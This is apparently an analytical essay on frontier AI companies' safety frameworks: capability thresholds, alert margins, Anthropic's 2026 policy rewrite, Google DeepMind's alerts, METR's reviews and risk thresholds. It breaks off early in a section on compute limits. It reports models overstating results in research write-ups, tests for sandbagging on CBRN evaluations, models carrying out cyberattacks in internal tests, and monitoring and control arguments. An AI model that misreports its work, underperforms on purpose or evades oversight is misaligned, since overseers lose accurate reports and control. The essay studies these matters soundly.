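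People also disagree about the breaks in trend in the Epoch index. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents. But nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's, which came with the first reasoning models, when agents were much weaker. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic simply began large-scale reasoning training later.

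If so, Anthropic's models did improve at double their former rate, but AI research assistance was not the reason. The similar size of the two speed-ups supports this reading, though nostalgebraist acknowledges that the data are sparse and noisy. Anthropic's wording is also ambiguous in another way, because the pace of "AI progress" could refer to the whole field or to Anthropic's own models. If it refers to the field, one company catching up with another does not count as an acceleration.

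The result can also depend on how the trend line is fitted. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models on an internal version of the index. The data fit well with a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast as before, which would fall short of a doubling. Fitting only a change of pace, with no jump, would count the gain from Mythos as acceleration and give a larger multiple. METR argued that a jump alone could not explain the data, but Anthropic allowed METR to share very little of the data with outsiders.

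The pace of progress measured over a short period can mislead, as two recent releases show. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a gain of five takes about four months. The two releases were just over two months apart, so the pace between them was almost exactly double that rate. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, which is presumably why Anthropic requires three generations for its baseline.

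The choice of benchmarks in an index can also affect whether it shows acceleration. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found none in the one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Capabilities may therefore have accelerated mainly where developers were training for them. This matters for automated research because it depends on many skills that are hard to train for directly.

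None of these scales has a natural unit. A loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that a model is becoming useful seven times as fast, and the value of a point on an index depends on the statistical model behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI partly avoid this problem by counting time. They ask whether progress that used to take two years now takes one, or whether progress that used to take 20 weeks now takes four. The answer still depends on how progress is measured, since o3 was barely ahead of GPT-4o by loss but more than a year and a half ahead by the index.

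### Can a model invent a training method?

A more direct approach is to give models a research problem and see what they discover. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method, and despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, they achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

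This is good evidence that Sol and Fable 5 could not have replaced a company's whole research staff, which must include people who can invent such methods. It comes from only one problem, but that problem tests inventiveness, which bug-fixing and code optimisation tasks do not. It is weak evidence about the pace condition, because models that never produce an original idea could still double the pace of progress by running researchers' experiments much faster.

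Tests like this also expire quickly. Once researchers publish a method, it enters the training data of later models, and testers need a new discovery that the models haven't seen. If AI takes over more of the research, there will be fewer purely human discoveries to use.

Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. Anthropic anticipates a more serious form of this problem in its policy, because by the time a model crosses the research threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research and analysis behind the company's own risk assessments. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence at that point, including careful analysis of whether AI has manipulated the evidence. If a company applies those standards only after a model crosses the threshold, it may already have relied on AI's account of its own work when deciding whether the threshold had been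 crossed.

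## Warning levels below the threshold: Google DeepMind's alerts and Anthropic's sixfold margin

A developer that starts preparing only when a model crosses a threshold will have its safeguards ready too late. The usual remedy is to set a lower level that triggers the preparation, and the distance between the two levels is a safety margin. The 8-point margin for the invented test in the first section covered only errors in the test, as if the model's ability were fixed. In practice, models keep improving between tests and while the developer builds the safeguards.

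Suppose ability on that test rises by 1 point a month, the developer tests every six months, and safeguards take four months to build. If a model scores just under the trigger today, a later model could score 6 points higher at the next test, and ability could rise another 4 points before the safeguards are ready. Adding the 8 points for error makes the required margin 18, so the trigger should be 42 instead of 52. If ability rises twice as fast, the margin has to be 28 and the trigger falls to 32. Testing every three months would reduce the margin by 3 points at the slower pace and 6 at the faster one.

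The reliability of a margin therefore depends on the testing schedule and the estimated pace of progress behind it. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 covered the timing or frequency of tests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both added a margin, but only Anthropic gave a number for it.

### Anthropic's sixfold margin

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set the margin at a sixfold increase in effective compute. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still that far below the threshold. The company also had to repeat the tests every three months.

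The time this margin gave depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic uses ninefold growth a year as an example, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes log 6 ÷ log 9 of a year, or about 9.8 months. The worst case is a model that tests just below the warning level, because the developer learns nothing more until the next test. The table shows how much of the margin would be left by the next test under three testing schedules.

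| | Ninefold growth a year | Double the pace (81-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a sixfold increase (the whole margin) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time for a fourfold increase | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Left at the next test, testing every three months | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Left at the next test, testing every six months | 3.8 months | None; the model crossed about five weeks earlier |
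| Left at the next test, testing every fourfold increase | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

A calendar schedule works well at the ordinary pace but can fail completely if progress speeds up. A compute schedule adjusts, because the fourfold increase arrives sooner. But it also leaves half as much time to build safeguards, and that work doesn't necessarily speed up when model progress does.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Most importantly, the tests in one domain, which Anthropic didn't name, "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Anthropic explained that it couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, so it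 had relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged the risk minimal because, for now, abilities improve fairly smoothly with scale, but it accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later. The revised policy dropped the sixfold figure and set a new schedule of every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements. The old interval was three months.

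At ninefold growth, the longer interval would have cut the worst-case warning from 6.8 months to 3.8. Anthropic justified the change by saying that rushed tests are worse and that the three-day delay had improved its elicitation. In the example above, waiting three more months reduces the margin by 3 points, so the longer interval is worthwhile if the extra time lets testers elicit more than 3 points of hidden ability. That depends on how the developer uses the time.

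### Why compute doesn't convert into ability

A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings. If a test score rises by 5 points with each doubling, the margin equals 13 points. At 1 point per doubling, it is less than 3 points, which is smaller than the error in the invented test. At 15 points per doubling, it is almost 40. To turn "sixfold" into a trigger score, a developer has to know how fast the score rises just beyond its best model, where it has no models to measure.

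Extrapolating from smaller models works only if performance improves smoothly with model size, and it may not for a complete cyberattack. Effective compute is also an average over everything a model can do. A few weeks of extra training on hacking might barely change it while greatly improving the ability the threshold covers. For the same model, a margin in compute might therefore be ample for biology but nearly useless for cybersecurity.

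This supports the objection that a margin nobody can measure gives false comfort. "Sixfold" sounds like an engineering tolerance, and readers of the 2023 policy could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic could check it. Removing the figure was more honest than keeping it. But the problem came to light because Anthropic had promised a specific margin and could report that its tests fell short of it. It is much harder to find that tests fall short when a policy requires models to be "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

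### Google DeepMind's levels and alerts

Google DeepMind's framework covers Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind sets a Critical Capability Level (CCL) by working out how a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. In the current version, from April 2026, a model reaches the cyber level if it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) if it gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

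Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each CCL, meant to show that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. This is the right aim, since it accounts for both the pace of progress and the time between tests. The company can base an alert on test scores, expert judgement or other information. If progress is too fast for the existing margin, it can also test more often or move the alert. It doesn't publish the size of the margin and says only that alerts are "marginally earlier than our CCLs".

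The time between assessments isn't fixed either. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and repeats it for a later version if the model's abilities have increased enough to undermine the case for safety. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its published test summaries, dates Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 4 Argon almost eight months after that. Google released several smaller models in between, which may have prompted other tests. Still, an alert set on the assumption that assessments are three months apart would come too late if the gap were eight months.

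Alerts matter most for automated research. One CCL in this area applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. Nobody can tell that a model has reached this level until the acceleration has happened, so the alert is the only advance notice. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) based its assessment on five research-engineering tasks that each take a person several hours. Gemini 3 Pro's combined score was well below the alert level. Google inferred that the model couldn't yet be speeding up AI research substantially, because it did poorly even on this narrow part of the work.

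### Cybersecurity: the same alert, four times

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach an alert, in cybersecurity. Google released it in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), last updated that May, Google put off a detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available.

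The cyber alert depends mainly on 50 hacking challenges, and especially on the 12 hardest, which test single skills such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Google gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut on two of those 11, but Google's experts counted them because they thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

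A test with one unsolved challenge left can't give much more warning. Google had anticipated this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Google took this as confirmation that the model was still below the CCL, released it, and kept its cyber safeguards in place.

The conclusion is reasonable, but a score of zero is weaker reassurance than it seems. A model able to solve one in five challenges of this kind would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. Scores on complete attacks can also rise abruptly once a model is reliable at each step, and Gemini 3 Pro had almost mastered the separate skills. The number of stages it completed in each of the 13 attacks would be a better measure of how close it was than the number of attacks it finished.

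In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert. In the model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents, Google again reported that the model was below the CCL and said it would continue to deploy mitigations.

### Biology: an alert that went away

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, reached the cyber alert and was also the first model to reach the CBRN alert. At first, Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the CCL itself. Google has a formal category for such models, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and adds safeguards to any model in it. After further analysis, the company concluded that Deep Think was below the level.

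Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert, although it wasn't a weaker model. It did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on a set of practical biology questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think in planning DNA cloning, and showed no significant change on a virology troubleshooting test. But Google had changed its framework. In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to single out the most serious threats. Google then began to assess how much additional real-world harm to expect, whereas it had previously looked mainly at a model's abilities.

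There is a good case for the new approach. Experts who questioned Gemini 3 Pro found that its answers were generally accurate but lacked the detail an attacker with few resources would need, and that most of the benefit was saved time. An alert based only on exam-style questions would not have reflected these findings. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices, and it kept its CBRN safeguards even without an alert.

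But the change removed the alert for a model that was, if anything, better at biology than the one that had triggered it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the definition. Google could answer this by reassessing Deep Think under the new definition, or by reporting each new model under both definitions for a year or so. Harm-based alerts also depend on estimates that Google calls "highly uncertain", for lack of historical data.

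### The lower tier added in 2026, and Gemini 4

On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts this as one of the update's two main changes. The other is a higher recommended standard of security for the misuse levels, intended to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google DeepMind has defined two TCLs so far:

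- The CBRN level applies when a model's help creates a "material risk" of attacks that could cause significant harm.
- The stealth and situational awareness level applies when a model understands its own circumstances, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that the company can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

Unlike an alert, a TCL is itself a threshold. When a model reaches one, the remaining risk must be assessed, and an internal body must accept that assessment before Google releases the model externally. The TCL for stealth was a CCL until April, with almost the same wording, but Google treated it as exploratory and attached no explicit rules for accepting the risk. It now has a lower rank but firmer consequences, which is probably an improvement.

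There is no TCL for cybersecurity, although Gemini models have repeatedly reached the alert in that domain. This matters because the cyber CCL covers only severe harm, and a model could cause a great deal of ordinary criminal damage before reaching it.

On 30 September 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep it from hackers, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This was more cautious than anything the cyber alert had visibly led to before. Google's framework treats small private releases as less risky, and lets the company skip the full assessment for some of them if an internal body accepts the risk.

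Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October, along with Dragan and Popa's (2026) post on the company's safety approach, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The report assesses Argon separately against the CCLs and the new TCLs, and considers whether the model recognised the CBRN tests and deliberately did badly on them. On automated research, it finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration", which suggests that Argon is below the acceleration level. It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved, which is the sort of partial progress an alert should pick up.

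On 28 October, 15 days after Argon's model card, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Google DeepMind's index still listed no card for Carbon on 23 November. This doesn't show that Google skipped an assessment, because the framework treats versions built mainly on the same foundational training run as one model and requires a new assessment only after a material increase in ability. But when a company releases a stronger model within weeks, what it counts as material can matter as much as where it sets the alert.

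### When an alert becomes routine

Between March 2025 and February 2026, four Gemini models reached the cyber alert. Each alert meant that the CCL might be reached before the next assessment, but in each of the three assessments after the first alert, Google found that it had not been. False alarms don't prove that an alert is bad. The developer in the invented example acts once there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and at that probability it should expect about 19 false alarms for each real one.

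Alerts become a problem if nothing new happens each time a model reaches one. Google DeepMind must then assess how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL) and draw up a response plan, but the framework doesn't specify what the plan must contain. The first version, from May 2024, was somewhat firmer. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, it called for pausing deployment or development, or adding protocols, if a model reached an alert before the safeguards were ready. The response plan can now include moving the alert closer to the CCL if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments only when a model has reached a CCL and poses a material risk that the company hasn't dealt with.

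Google says it applies safeguards before a model reaches the CCL as part of its normal practice, and it judged that those on Gemini 3 Pro would "substantially reduce the risk posed" in cybersecurity. On this view, "continue to deploy mitigations" is an adequate response to an alert, because the safeguards are already in place. A flexible plan also avoids heavy spending on a false alarm. The alert threshold should change if better tests show that it was set at the wrong level.

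The reply is convincing about the first alert but less so about the fourth. By then, a model that solved half of the hard challenges set off the same alert as one that solved almost all of them. Moving the alert may be justified, but the company decides this just after a model has reached it, when the company has most to gain from a higher one. If the company published the old and new positions with its reasons, outsiders could check whether the move was justified.

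A modest, fixed response to each alert would also help, such as halving the time to the next assessment. This would be far less disruptive than a pause. It would also widen the margin in practice, without anyone having to measure it, because less could change before the next test.

The framework's baseline for misuse CCLs is fixed, but when Google DeepMind later decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it can consider that competitors already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. This allows the drift that a fixed baseline is meant to prevent, and no alert below the threshold would stop it.

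## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite: from fixed levels to written risk arguments

Google DeepMind dealt with uncertainty by adding warning levels below its thresholds. Since 2024, Anthropic has instead gradually replaced levels fixed in advance with written arguments about how much risk its models pose.

### How Anthropic moved away from preset levels

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic named some of the tests it would use. It also promised to have tests ready for each AI Safety Level by the time it developed models at the level below.

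In its October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. Under the revised policy, Anthropic was to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This let it use the best evidence available at the time, but outsiders could no longer look up a test in the policy and check whether the model had passed it. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after this revision, objecting to the shift from precise thresholds to qualitative descriptions.

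In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be close to the threshold for biological weapons but far from the one for automated research, so a single level number combines abilities that improve at different speeds. Anthropic instead committed to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

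Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the remaining higher levels. According to GovAI, Anthropic had come to think it was "overly rigid" to specify safeguards for much more advanced models.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. The first is the zone of ambiguity, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. The second is that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first, and efforts on safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States. The third is that a company acting alone may be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. The research organisation RAND has defined a security standard, SL5, for stopping the world's most capable hackers, and describes it as "currently not possible".

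Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 despite ambiguity about whether they were required, because it could do so without halting development. At a higher level, the same caution might have meant halting development because nobody yet knows how to provide the required security, on evidence too weak to persuade any competitor to halt as well. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels in a way that would make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

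GovAI also reports the argument that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have forced it to add very costly safeguards or pause. The same argument applies to any threshold with expensive consequences. Gradual progress makes the problem worse because a company can nearly always defend the judgment that its latest model is still just below the threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for entry-level research, but admitted that this was getting hard to judge. The determination may well have been right, but Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching it.

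Anthropic reduced this conflict of interest by making the consequences of crossing a threshold less burdensome for itself. It could instead have kept the consequences and reduced the conflict by letting an outside body decide whether a threshold had been crossed.

### What a threshold still triggers

For its thresholds, the current policy sets out safeguards that Anthropic plans to apply whatever its competitors do and safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry.

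Anthropic's own plans are modest. For chemical and biological weapons, it will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, it will describe what its models can do and how it monitors them. For automated research, it will pursue the relevant goals in a public document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. Under them, developers at some thresholds should provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. The recommendations also include RAND's SL4 standard, which is meant to prevent governments from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but doesn't promise to carry them out alone.

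| Situation | Policy before February 2026 | Policy since then |
|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help novices make known biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least ASL-3 safeguards |
| A model can fully automate entry-level AI research | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks from misalignment | No threshold |
| A model can dramatically accelerate AI research | Stronger security than ASL-3 | Anthropic pursues its roadmap goals; an outside review may be mandatory |
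| Anthropic can't keep risk acceptably low | An implied commitment to pause, with an exception for competition | Anthropic may continue, and explains its reasoning in a Risk Report |

The roadmap covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. By 2 April, just over five weeks after publishing the first roadmap, it had met two of them by launching "moonshot" research projects in information security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve safeguards. Both goals involved starting or describing work. Others are harder to meet, such as finding a way to attack its own systems that outperforms the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. But Anthropic has already published these goals, so a model that crosses the research threshold adds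 little to the company's stated plans.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and any internal models it thinks pose significant additional risks. In the report, Anthropic has to do three things that a system card doesn't require. It must estimate the overall danger, explain why it is going ahead, and describe any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry.

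Mandatory outside review is one of the few consequences that still depends on a threshold. Under the February version, an independent reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. The reviewer must assess whether the redactions materially change the conclusions. The definition of "highly capable" is nearly the same as the research threshold, which is the hardest of the four to apply. Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies and whether its own redactions are significant.

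In late April, Anthropic made outside review less dependent on its own judgement. It authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to request a review and approve the reviewers. The trust and the board must also approve any Risk Report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

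### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Anthropic's earlier commitments always had an exception. GovAI traces it to the 2023 policy, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy had a much broader exception, under which Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make the case to the US government for regulation.

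OpenAI's provision for relaxing its safeguards when a competitor releases a high-risk system works similarly. OpenAI starts with stronger safeguards and may lower them, while Anthropic now starts with weaker ones and adds more if competitors do so or if it has a clear enough lead to slow down. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

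The starting point matters even if developers are equally willing to cooperate. Suppose two developers would each accept expensive safeguards as long as the other has them. If they start with the safeguards, both can keep them indefinitely, but if they start without them, each will wait for the other to add them first. OpenAI's approach is vulnerable to a single careless competitor, while Anthropic's needs someone to go first. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards helps, because a developer that goes first can expect at least one competitor to follow.

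### The lost commitment to pause

Anthropic had previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from an implied commitment to pause. He defended the change by arguing that strong enough regulation did not look likely and that the highest security standards were not yet achievable.

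Nathan Calvin of Encode AI listed the change among actions that he thought called Anthropic's commitment to safety into question. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argued more generally that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it remains among the leading developers.

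This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it has no obvious limit. If Anthropic is useful because it stays at the frontier, its reason to continue is just as strong when its models are more dangerous. A commitment to pause sets a limit before the company has a valuable model it wants to release.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). So a company can slow down without a threshold that requires it. But competitors and governments can't plan around a slowdown that depends on the company's judgement at the time.

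GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reacted negatively to the rewrite at first, then became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to maintain a commitment it would not follow. In their view, keeping the pause commitment and relying on its exception for competitors would have given Anthropic an incentive to understate the risk its models added. They also valued the new information about internal models. Their main concern was that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also regretted the loss of a credible signal, because people would react much more strongly to a pause than to a Risk Report that called a model's risk unacceptable and was followed by its release.

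Critics also worry that a written argument is easier to adjust than a fixed threshold. If a company misses a specific commitment, such as the sixfold margin, the miss is visible, but with a written argument it can keep the same conclusion after a disappointing result by giving more weight to other considerations.

Yet a fixed threshold constrains a company only if the company can't rewrite it shortly before an assessment. Anthropic revised its research threshold on 8 July 2026, and its next Risk Report assessed the models it had on 15 July. The revision had a sound rationale, but under it, AI work that only offset a slowdown in human research would no longer count as crossing the threshold.

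### The argument in the August 2026 report

Anthropic had tried the new method before adopting it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

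By August 2026, the Risk Report had grown to 186 pages. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight main claims, some with several supporting claims. Roughly in order, Anthropic argues that:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- The misalignment it already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that it has missed is very unlikely to be pervasive, and the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
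- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other controls would probably prevent it, though Anthropic is less sure of this for pervasive misalignment.
- It has considered the right threats, and the risk that someone has deliberately engineered a model to be misaligned is low.

This structure lets critics identify the step they reject. It also shows how small disagreements compound. Suppose one reader puts the chance of hidden, pervasive misalignment at 1% and thinks controls would stop 70% of the resulting catastrophes, which leaves a risk of 0.3%. Another reader's estimates of 5% and 55% leave 2.25%, more than seven times as much, though both readers might describe the misalignment as very unlikely and the controls as somewhat likely to work.

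Anthropic lists several weaknesses in its own case, including the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". It also had Claude review the assessment. This may catch errors in the reasoning, but Claude's approval is poor evidence that Claude can be trusted.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing cyberattacks that its models had carried out during internal tests. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Under a policy based only on capability thresholds, Anthropic would have had no obvious reason to raise its estimate after the cyberattacks, because they were evidence of the models' behaviour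 and the company's controls as much as of the models' ability.

The report also covers Anthropic's own mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the sections on a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and on agents that had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. A capability test would not have revealed either problem.

### METR's reviews of the new method

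METR had already reviewed an argument of this kind. In a February report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

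This last objection matters most when progress is gradual, because showing that a model can't do the whole job provides little evidence about the risk from a model that does half of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

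Outside review led to corrections. Anthropic planned changes to the February report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, it had likewise received a revised draft three weeks after the original.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

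Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the review.

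Arguing that models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage brings back the problem that the rewrite was supposed to ease, because someone still has to judge when that will stop being true. Each new model weakens the argument a little, and there may be no obvious point at which it fails. A written risk argument therefore still needs something like a capability threshold, at least for the step that depends on limited ability.

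In the August report, Anthropic said that the pace of AI progress had not doubled, but that it was "less confident" in this assessment. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by that date.

METR based this on much greater access to Anthropic's data, most of which it could not share. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep competitors from using the information to speed up their own work. This concern is legitimate and will grow, because the best evidence that AI is accelerating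 research is often a description of how to accelerate it. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and tell readers which important evidence was missing. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature when they don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims provide some of the structure she wants, but they are still hard to falsify, because a year without a catastrophe is compatible with both a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-ten risk.

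### Limits on risk instead of capability

One alternative is to set a limit on the risk itself. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare this approach with capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be, so whether a model crosses it depends on safeguards and the number of potential attackers as well as the model's capabilities.

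As an example with invented numbers, suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Suppose also that 200 groups a year would attempt such an attack and that, without safeguards, the model raises each group's chance of success by 2 in a million. The added risk is 200 × 2 ÷ 1,000,000, or 4 in 10,000, which is four times the limit. The developer can release the model only with safeguards that keep at least three-quarters of those groups from getting its help.

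This calculation suits gradual progress well because the safeguards required increase smoothly with the model's ability. If a model exceeds the limit by a factor of two, its safeguards must stop half the groups, and at a factor of four they must stop three-quarters. The calculation also gives a reason for setting a capability threshold at a particular point. With 200 groups, the limit is a chance of one in two million per group, so a model that adds less than this needs no safeguards.

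The objection is that nobody knows the inputs. With 20 groups, the same model would be below the limit without any safeguards, but with 2,000, the safeguards would have to stop 97.5% of them. No laboratory trial could detect a change in probability of one in two million, and Anterola and colleagues declined to estimate the frequency of such attacks. A precise limit could therefore give false confidence, and a developer eager to release a model could choose the estimate that permits it.

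Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to base release decisions on directly. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic has adopted only part of this approach. It now estimates overall risk in every Risk Report, but its policy does not specify a level of risk at which the company must stop.

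## Limits on computing power: supercomputer exports and AI training

A regulator who doesn't trust estimates of risk can regulate something easier to measure. Lawmakers have twice chosen computing power, first to control exports of supercomputers and later to decide which AI models need special attention. A limit on computing power is precise, and anyone with the right specifications can check whether a machine or a training run exceeds it. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and in both cases the relationship between the two kept changing.

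### A number for supercomputers

From 1984, the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, jointly controlled exports of the ten or so fastest machines, which they listed by name. In 1991, they replaced the list with a numerical threshold for computing power. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tell this history in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study that the US government commissioned.

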